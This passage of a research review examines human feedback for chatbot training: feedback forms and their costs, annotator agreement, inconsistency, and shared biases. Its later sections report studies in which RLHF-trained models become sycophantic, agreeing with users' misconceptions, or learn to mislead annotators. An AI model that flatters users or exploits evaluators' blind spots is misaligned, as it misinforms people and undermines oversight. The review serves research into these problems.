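| Preferences only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| A random form for each prompt | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three forms for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
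| Form chosen by perplexity | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Six researchers compared answers to 300 prompts from chatbots trained by the perplexity rule and chatbots trained on preferences alone. With DPO, they preferred the perplexity-rule chatbot in 51.4% of cases and the other in 19.1%. With PPO, the figures were 33.8% and 17.9%, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

Mixing the forms of feedback helped only when each form was matched to prompts of the right difficulty. A random mixture did worse than preferences alone, and so did using all three forms together, even though that gave the model three times as much feedback. When the team reversed the rule and used preferences for the easiest prompts and critiques for the hardest, the average score from a separate reward model fell from 1.01 to 0.67, which was lower than the score for any single form.

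The human comparison matters because that reward model was also used to help choose the rule, so its scores are weak independent evidence. The rule may not hold for feedback from human annotators. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied all the training feedback, including the refinements, so Vicuna was partly learning to imitate a stronger chatbot. The experiment also doesn't account for the different amounts of time people need to give the three forms of feedback.

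Perplexity also measures a chatbot's confidence rather than its accuracy. If a chatbot assigns a high probability to the wrong answer that water boils at 100 °C on a mountain, the question would be classed as easy and the chatbot would receive a critique, which wouldn't help much unless it included the right temperature.

### Six forms of feedback in simulated tasks

The study by Metz and colleagues compared more forms of feedback than any other in this group, but it involved no people or chatbots. A program generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description for ten control tasks, from walking to merging into motorway traffic. Each reward model learned from 10,000 items of one form, and a new agent then trained on that model's scores.

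Other forms matched or beat comparisons on many of the tasks. Descriptions did best overall, and demonstrations did best at teaching a simulated swimmer. But each description here gave the average true reward for a group of similar situations, a number few people could supply. The program also produced demonstrations as easily as ratings, so equal numbers of items may not take equal effort for human annotators.

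When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy than those learned from descriptions. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that these errors stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between an original and its corrected version.

Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single form of feedback for a simulated runner, but no better than a typical single form for a two-legged walker. Early tests suggested that using a selection of the forms would work better than using all of them. Yu and colleagues found something similar with chatbots, which did worse with all kinds of feedback together than with one well-chosen kind for each prompt.

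### Gain per hour of human work

The table gives the time annotators took for each form, including two experiments from earlier sections.

| Experiment | Material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries of up to 48 tokens | Choosing between two: 62 seconds. Commenting: 183 seconds. Writing: 196 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Answers to factual questions | Ranking or marking: about 6 minutes. Writing: about 15 minutes |
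| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers about a document | Ranking: 419 seconds. Ranking and marking: 455 seconds |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | One translated sentence | Marking: roughly 10 seconds. Correcting: roughly 50 seconds |

The evidence best supports asking annotators who have to read long responses anyway to mark the faults as well as choose the best response. Marking adds little time, and in the only experiment that trained chatbots on rewrites of the marked passages, the gain was large but uncertain. The evidence for asking annotators to write the corrections themselves is weaker because it comes from translation, where marking faults worked at least as well for the same effort.

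AI judges can also produce ordinary rankings for less money than people can. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic pairs improved the helpfulness of three small models at least as much as human pairs did. Human pairs beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. They never beat it on summaries.

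An AI judge scored those results and may have favoured the synthetic data. But $1.30 is a low price for careful human work. At $15 an hour, it pays for about five minutes, and a single ranking took seven minutes in the experiment with marked passages. If a model can supply ordinary rankings this cheaply, people's time is probably better spent on feedback it can't supply, such as pointing out errors it would miss.

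Correcting may be less of a burden than the translation study suggests. *onPanda* (2026) describes a tool for correcting responses token by token, which shades the tokens where the model's uncertainty was highest. Three annotators rated its workload at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two other annotation tools. One annotator said that ranking had forced them to keep a very long context in mind. In everyday use, annotators typed only 0.9% of the tokens in the finished responses and picked another 2.1% from the model's alternatives. However, workload scores from three people can't show which kind of feedback produces the better chatbot.

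So far, no published experiment appears to have collected human corrections and human rankings of the same chatbot's responses on equal budgets, then trained a recent large model on each. Raghavendra et al. and Banerjee et al. controlled the budget but didn't include corrections, and the translation studies included corrections but not rankings.

Researchers can't simply reuse corrections made for an older system. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that people had corrected for such a system, with the aim of training a new 120-billion-parameter model on them. The corrected texts were still closer to the old system's wording than to the new model's. When translations were scored against these texts, better ones scored worse because they departed further from the old system's wording. A fair experiment would need new corrections of the current model's responses,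 and judges who compare the results without using anyone's corrected text as the standard.

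## Disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in one annotator

The experiments above took annotators' judgements as given, but those judgements often conflict. Two annotators may pick different winners from the same responses, and one annotator may judge the same item differently the second time. The two problems are easy to confuse because an inconsistent annotator will also seem to disagree with everyone else.

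### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same judgement. It overstates how reliable annotators are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people who toss coins to choose between two options will agree on about half the items. Chance agreement is even higher when one answer is much more common. If two annotators each accept 90% of responses at random, they will agree on about 82%, since both will accept 81% and both will reject 1%.

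Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two annotators who each accept 90% of responses would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.17.

One of the larger recent measurements is the 71.4% agreement between experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, mentioned earlier. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They had to pick one report from each pair, and the software randomised which appeared first, so chance agreement is 50%:

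κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

The experts' agreement was therefore a little less than halfway between guessing and perfect. This counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale from 1977, though the scale's boundaries are only a convention. All three experts chose the same report for 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.503, and on science and technology, at 0.476. It was lowest on daily life, at 0.371, and the arts, at 0.348. One would expect this order, since a legal claim is easier to check than a judgement about a painting. But raw agreement only ranged from about 75% to about 67%, so experts disagreed about a quarter of the time even on law.

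These figures depend on the reports being compared as well as on the annotators. The team produced several reports on each question and kept only the two best, because an obviously bad report would have taught the model little. Agreement would presumably have been higher if the reports in each pair had differed more in quality.

Earlier figures are similar or lower. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported about 73% agreement among the annotators who worked on InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. The table also includes a result from CH-Wang and colleagues, whose four annotators all judged the same 100 items. The values marked "calculated" assume chance agreement of 50%.

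| Who judged what | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, research reports (2026) | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Annotators, long answers about a document (2025) | about 74% (calculated) | 0.47 |
| InstructGPT annotators, chatbot responses (2022) | about 73% | about 0.46 (calculated) |
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers, chatbot responses (2022) | about 63% | about 0.26 (calculated) |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the groups judged different material under different rules. Hiring specialists has not visibly raised agreement, but specialists also judge harder comparisons.

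The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model could predict its experts' preferences. This is right only if the experts disagreed because the reports were equally good. The two assumptions used earlier to explain the figure lead to different limits. If the experts agreed on 43% of pairs and guessed on the rest, the best possible model would match 0.43 + 0.57/2, or about 71%, of the majority labels. If each expert instead picked the better report 83% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, and a model that always picked the better report would match the majority label that often.

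Under both assumptions, about 57% of the verdicts should also be unanimous, which is almost exactly what the team found. Agreement figures alone therefore can't show whether the labels contain mistakes that a better model could correct for or arbitrary choices that no model could predict.

### Agreement on marked passages and corrections

Kappa suits comparisons because every annotator chooses from the same short list of options. But a mark on the text can start and end at any word, so researchers have to decide what counts as agreement before they can measure it.

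Suppose two annotators mark the error in response B, "At 3,000 metres water always boils at 100 °C." One marks "100 °C" and the other marks "always boils at 100 °C". The marks differ, so exact agreement is zero. If "°C" counts as a word, they share two of the five words that either annotator marked, an overlap of 40%. Both marks are in the same sentence, so sentence-level agreement is 100%. Wu and colleagues used sentence-level agreement for factual errors and reported 92%.

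CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible exact agreement between annotators, both on the passages they marked and on the reasons they ticked. They argue that this doesn't mean the annotators actively disagreed. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so an annotator might accept a colleague's marks as reasonable without having made the same ones.

Two annotators can mark different faults in a response without disagreeing about any of them. Suppose a response has ten faults, and the annotators would agree about all ten, but each marks only five, picked at random. On average, both will mark 2.5 of the 7.5 faults that at least one of them marks, an overlap of only a third.

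The argument is still untested, because CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to review one another's marks. Choshen and Abend ran a similar review of grammar corrections, and their workers accepted even the rarest corrections 78% of the time. Such a review is probably also the better way to measure agreement on corrections, because exact matching would count two equally good wordings of the same correction as a disagreement.

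Low overlap between the faults annotators mark creates a problem for training, even when nobody disagrees. It suggests that each annotator marks only some of the faults they would recognise. If a method labels all unmarked text as error-free, as Fine-Grained RLHF does, the model will learn that many of the unmarked faults are acceptable.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) sorts disagreements over chatbot responses into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. An annotator makes an error, for example, by preferring response B because of a wrong belief about boiling points.

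A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out something the annotator needs to judge the answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An annotator from Sabah could reasonably prefer 1963, and one from Kuala Lumpur 1957. A response that explained both dates might satisfy them both.

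Annotators can also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Their choices will conflict even if each of them judges carefully. Clearer guidelines could remove much of this disagreement, because it is about what the instruction means.

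Guidelines can't remove disagreements about values. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians cited by Chua and colleagues, 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If annotators compared two chatbot responses that took opposite sides, the preferred response would depend largely on whom the developer had hired.

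On some prompts, there may be no important difference between the responses. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgements of responses to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Some judgements were ratings and others were pairwise comparisons, and 25 people judged each item. The 25 annotators were often split over which response was better. With only three annotators, such a split would often look like a two-to-one majority, and the developer could not tell how close it was.

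PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. For this dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries scored chatbot responses. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. A project that hires a few dozen annotators in one country will record less of this variety, so it may appear more reliable.

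### What a majority label discards

Most developers who collect several judgements of a pair reduce them to a single label. In the study of research reports, the label was the majority's choice, and about 42% of the labels came from a two-to-one split. These labels look the same as unanimous ones in the training data.

A majority label records only which response won, so a model trained on it treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. Training on the individual votes would preserve the difference, because the reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model reflects how the votes were divided.

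A single reward can't show whether annotators are divided or indifferent, even when the reward model learns from every vote. Suppose a question about grief has a practical answer and a consoling one, and half of annotators strongly prefer each. For another question, the two answers are nearly identical, and annotators pick at random. Both votes split evenly, so the reward gap is zero in both cases, although a developer might want to offer the divided group a choice. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges match people's ratings less well on responses that annotators disagree about, even when the responses are similar in overall quality.

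Chua and colleagues tried to measure how many acceptable responses go unrecorded when annotators pick only one winner. They wrote prompts about topics that Malaysians discuss online, choosing situations in which cultural, religious or regional background might affect the answer. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three judging each prompt. They marked each of the prompt's three responses as acceptable or unacceptable, so they could accept all three or none.

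At least two responses had majority support on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). Choosing one winner discards the others. It also exaggerated the differences between positions. The response in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, but A had majority support on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. With only three votes per response, ties for first place must have been common, so a tie-breaking rule may explain much of A's lead.

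The figure of 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result therefore shows that the participants were willing to accept most responses, but not that they agreed on which ones deserved it. Their written reasons are better evidence of shared views, since some gave coherent local or practical grounds for a response that lost.

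There is still a good case for combining the votes. A chatbot normally has to give one answer, and its developer needs a rule for choosing it. When annotators disagree because of careless mistakes, a majority is more reliable than an individual. Under the 83% assumption above, a vote among three cuts the error rate from 17% to about 8%. Keeping every response that any annotator accepts would also keep the false ones. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that a losing response isn't necessarily valid, but they object that the winning label doesn't show whether it is.

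Individual votes are a reasonable compromise for developers who already have them, since they require no extra data collection and show how close each decision was. Neither method helps if most annotators make the same mistake.

### When one person scores the same thing twice

Combining votes makes sense only if each vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether it does in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drawing on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. Later experiments found that people can choose one of two options and then rate the other higher, and that they make different decisions when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

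To look for similar behaviour in chatbot feedback, the researchers analysed two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses on a scale up to 100, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, then paired similar prompts scored by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

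| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The first percentage counts every pair equally, so annotators with many pairs have more influence on it. The second is the median of the annotators' individual rates, so each annotator counts equally, even one with very few pairs. The two can differ widely. If one annotator has eight consistent pairs and two others have a single inconsistent pair each, two of the ten pairs are inconsistent, or 20%, but the median annotator's rate is 100%.

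PluriHarms shows almost no gap because 100 annotators scored nearly all of the same seven pairs of prompts, so each annotator had about equal weight. In PRISM, the uneven number of pairs could explain the gap, but more likely the median of 56.4% comes from a larger set of pairs. The paper's appendix also gives the PRISM count for a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent, which is close to the median.

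Ghafouri and colleagues report an average score difference of 23.7 points for PRISM, which suggests the same thing. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 59 on average to produce that figure. The 44 inconsistent pairs that the team examined individually differed by only 35.

The larger set probably doesn't measure inconsistency. It includes 26,582 pairs with identical prompts, about 19 for each of its 1,396 annotators. Few people would type the same message that often, but PRISM shows people several models' responses to one message, and pairing those responses would produce about this many pairs. Someone who gives one model's response 80 and another's 40 is expressing a preference, which is what Kirk and colleagues set out to collect. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of similar items is therefore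 doubtful, and 19.9% is the safer figure.

Even the lower figures include differences that annotators might have been right to make. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 70 had the same prompt but responses that weren't identical. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Annotators gave that prompt a clearly higher score about 106 times, which accounts for more than two fifths of the 240 inconsistencies.

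The other three PluriHarms pairs provide a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. Each annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, between 16 and 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

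Large differences were much rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor prompts (24%). But annotators as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output, so some annotators may have seen a real difference in intent. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

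### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and assigned each pair to one of four categories.

| Category | What it means | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 |
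| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator cares about the issue but hasn't reached a firm view | 1 |

In the clearest case of a non-attitude, one annotator scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A person had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. It's hard to think of a preference that would produce all three scores.

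In a typical constructed preference, a chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one annotator scored the answer 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which of these the annotator had in mind. In one of the measurement artifacts, an annotator gave 1 and 47 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which suggests that they didn't read it properly one of those times. In the only unsettled preference, an annotator gave 63 and 85 to a response that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

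The categories help explain why inconsistency should be handled in more than one way. A score for a greeting may contain no information about values, in which case averaging more such scores won't help. A constructed preference contains some information about what the annotator considers important, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can train on it. For example, a reward model can represent the weak preference of someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts.

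The researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases can't show how often people change their score for an identical item, or that 57% of annotators' judgements are non-attitudes. The researchers classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this is partly because they used the type of content to help decide the category.

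Some of the 44 may have other explanations. The researchers matched the prompt and response but not the conversation before them, and "You're welcome" may deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad. Four of the nine PRISM examples they print also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which may mean the annotator had no opinion, not that they had changed their mind.

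These are also ratings, whereas most reward models learn from rankings. An annotator whose score for a response drops from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues say that judgements are likely to be stable when the responses clearly differ in quality, and they are most concerned about questions of value, such as harm or political neutrality. Their evidence doesn't show how often annotators would reverse a pairwise choice.

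Repeating items doesn't reveal every problem with an annotator's preferences. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be consistent even if the developer meant something else.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

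They then removed the highly inconsistent annotators and recalculated the majority label for each prompt. For 18.6% of prompts, the label changed between harmful and not harmful. The choice of whose judgements to keep could therefore change which requests a chatbot learns to refuse.

It's less clear that the new labels are better. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, particularly in small groups. Part of the correlation may come from the scale. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so they will appear both strict and reliable. Filtering by consistency could then favour people who make few distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

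Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that inconsistency is only noise, which averages out over enough judgements. They reply that it doesn't average out if it pushes scores in one direction, as it seems to in PluriHarms. A stronger objection is that developers could add terms to the reward model for each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible but argue that a judgement with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and a single measure of noise would combine them. Their argument is persuasive where developers can tell the two kinds of judgement apart, but the researchers had to read all 44 cases to do so.

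Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the prompt. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of it, so it isn't limited to an obvious group of poor annotators. But passing a check doesn't prove that someone read every response carefully, and the measurement artifacts they describe look like inattention.

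They answer the objection that repeated items cost too much by saying that a small number would be enough to learn something. They acknowledge that human feedback may matter less as automatic rewards spread, but expect it to remain central to safety and personalisation. Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in companies' datasets, or how much they affect the finished chatbots. PRISM and PluriHarms were convenient to study because they contain repeated or similar items, which most feedback datasets lack.

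### Repeating a comparison after three days

Unlike the PRISM analysis, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which pairwise comparisons were deliberately repeated. People supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, along with a profile of their interests and recent experiences. For each question, a model wrote one response with access to this personal information and one without it. Participants then rated one response as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same.

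Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% aren't all reversals, because participants could also have called the responses about the same the second time. Even so, the result is poor for people judging answers to their own questions. They knew what they had wanted to ask, so they probably didn't misunderstand the prompt.

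Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones (73.9% against 58.6%), which fits the reasoning behind the scaled loss, where a "slightly better" label counts for less. The researchers also tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. But there were so few comparisons that the difference in stability could be due to chance. The comparisons came from only ten people, and one or two who often changed their choices could account for much of the result.

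If a person has a fixed preference but expresses it correctly only 80% of the time, they will agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of repeated comparisons, ignoring ties. Two people with the same preferences and the same error rate would also agree with each other 68% of the time. This is close to the 71.4% agreement between different experts who compared research reports. Apparent differences of opinion between annotators could therefore be inconsistency within each annotator.

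The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't show how much of the experts' disagreement arose this way. To find out, researchers would need several annotators to judge the same pairs and then judge them again later. Annotators who repeat their own choices but still disagree with one another probably have different values or read the task differently. If they can't repeat their own choices, a reward model tailored to each person would mostly learn noise.

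## Errors that annotators share

Collecting more judgements reduces the effect of random slips, but it doesn't help when most annotators make the same mistake. When they do, measures of agreement and self-consistency make them look reliable.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose that before RLHF, a chatbot asked for the boiling point of water gives the right answer (response A) 70% of the time and a wrong one (response B) 30% of the time. Three groups of annotators compare A and B. Everyone in the first group knows that A is right, but they choose B by accident in 20% of comparisons. Everyone in the second group knows it too, but they choose B by accident in 45% of comparisons. In the third group, nobody chooses by accident, but 60% of the annotators believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere and choose B.

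In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses A over B. Training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap / β), so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) shifts the chatbot further toward the response with the higher reward.

| Annotators | Choose A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A (β = 1) | Chatbot gives A (β = 0.1) |
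|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random slips | 80% | 1.39 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 45% random slips | 55% | 0.20 | 74% | 95% |
| 60% share a false belief | 40% | −0.41 | 61% | 4% |

The second group's judgements are only slightly better than chance, but they still improve the chatbot if there are enough of them to detect the difference. (With about 400 judgements, 55% is two standard errors above 50%.) The third group's judgements make the chatbot worse. When 60% of them favour the false answer, strong optimization leads the chatbot to give that answer 96% of the time. Hiring more people from this group also makes the majority label less accurate. A majority vote picks B 65% of the time with three annotators and 75% of the time with eleven.

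A reward model can also repeat shared errors on prompts that no annotator saw. If annotators consistently favour longer responses, for example, the model can learn to score longer responses higher. Random slips have no connection with the text, so the model can't predict them in new responses.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in four public datasets. In 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. In the worst case it kept 78.9%, so if its best accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, barely better than guessing. Their conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong is therefore too generous. They also found that noise pulled the predicted preferences toward 50:50 more than it reversed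 them, as in the first two rows of the table.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for the effect of a biased reward. If p is the share of bad responses before training, the share changes by:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the bad and the good responses, and Z is the average over all of them. For the third group at β = 0.1, the formula gives an increase of 66 percentage points, from 30% to 96%. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the increase is small if the chatbot almost never makes the mistake before training. A chatbot that gave response B once in a thousand times before training would give it about 5% of the time afterwards. Because of the exponential, a few bad responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common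 and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

### Longer responses

A preference for length is hard to separate from a preference for content, since a longer response can include more. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, for example, people often preferred the longer summaries, probably because they covered important points that the first summaries had left out.

Two 2023 studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offer clearer evidence of harm. In one, people approved flawed responses that were verbose. In the other, researchers trained a model against a reward model that had learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the trained model produced longer, lower-quality responses.

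These results don't show how strongly annotators prefer length for its own sake. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the length of a response without changing its content. The direction of the bias also depends on the instructions annotators receive. Nvidia's rule of preferring the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, for example, could teach a reward model a bias toward shorter responses.

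### Confident wording

Response B is confidently worded, and an annotator who doesn't know the boiling point may take that as a sign that it's correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed several models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the annotators. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second marked which kinds of error it contained, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

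Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but it's unclear which causes the other, because being good may also make a response sound more assertive.

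An earlier part of the study helps explain the result. The researchers compared the overall scores for 900 responses with the errors that other annotators had marked in them. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also reported more factual errors in responses written for a different prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then judge the details to fit it.

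They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models rated equal in quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in more than their training. The researchers' own checks aren't a neutral standard. But the bias can arise wherever annotators don't look things up, and those on OpenAI's Project Lily in 2026 don't check facts beyond obvious mistakes.

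### Agreement with the user

Suppose a user writes, "Water boils at 100 °C everywhere, so my pasta will take the usual time at 3,000 metres, right?" A sycophantic response, one that flatters the user or agrees too readily, would be "yes".

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people preferred sycophantic responses in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the features with the largest effects. Annotators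 also favoured truthful responses.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each, five crowd workers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive, sycophantic one that agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human judgements, scored the sycophantic response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the sycophantic response higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

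The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't tell whether a good argument supported a true claim or a false one.

During reinforcement learning with this reward model, flattering feedback and responses that repeated users' mistakes both became more common. But some kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses.

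Work from 2026 suggests that human preference data is biased towards agreeing with users, but that the bias is smaller and less general than many researchers had assumed. A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response supported it. In checks on 398 examples, the model's judgements matched people's about 92% of the time.

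| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For valid factual claims, the preference for the more agreeable response was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The size of the bias therefore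 depends on who is judging and what they are judging.

Unlike the estimates from 2023, these figures don't hold other features constant, so an agreeable response may have won because it was also more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims, where agreement is deserved, may learn simply that agreeing earns a reward.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

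This is good evidence that preference pairs aren't the only source of sycophancy, and probably not the main one in these models. Annotators could still be partly responsible, because people who write demonstrations can also flatter and agree too readily. The result may not hold for companies that train on other preference data, and these companies rarely publish models from each stage of training.

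### Judging answers one could not have written

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, anyone can check a crossword answer against the letters already filled in. But checking a treatment plan or a long summary can take nearly as much knowledge and time as writing it. An annotator who lacks the knowledge or the time will rely on features that are easy to see, such as length, tone or apparent logic.

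Improving the chatbot can make its remaining errors harder for annotators to notice. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and annotators notice 10 of them. If training removes those 10 errors, only 10 wrong answers remain, but annotators will miss all of them.

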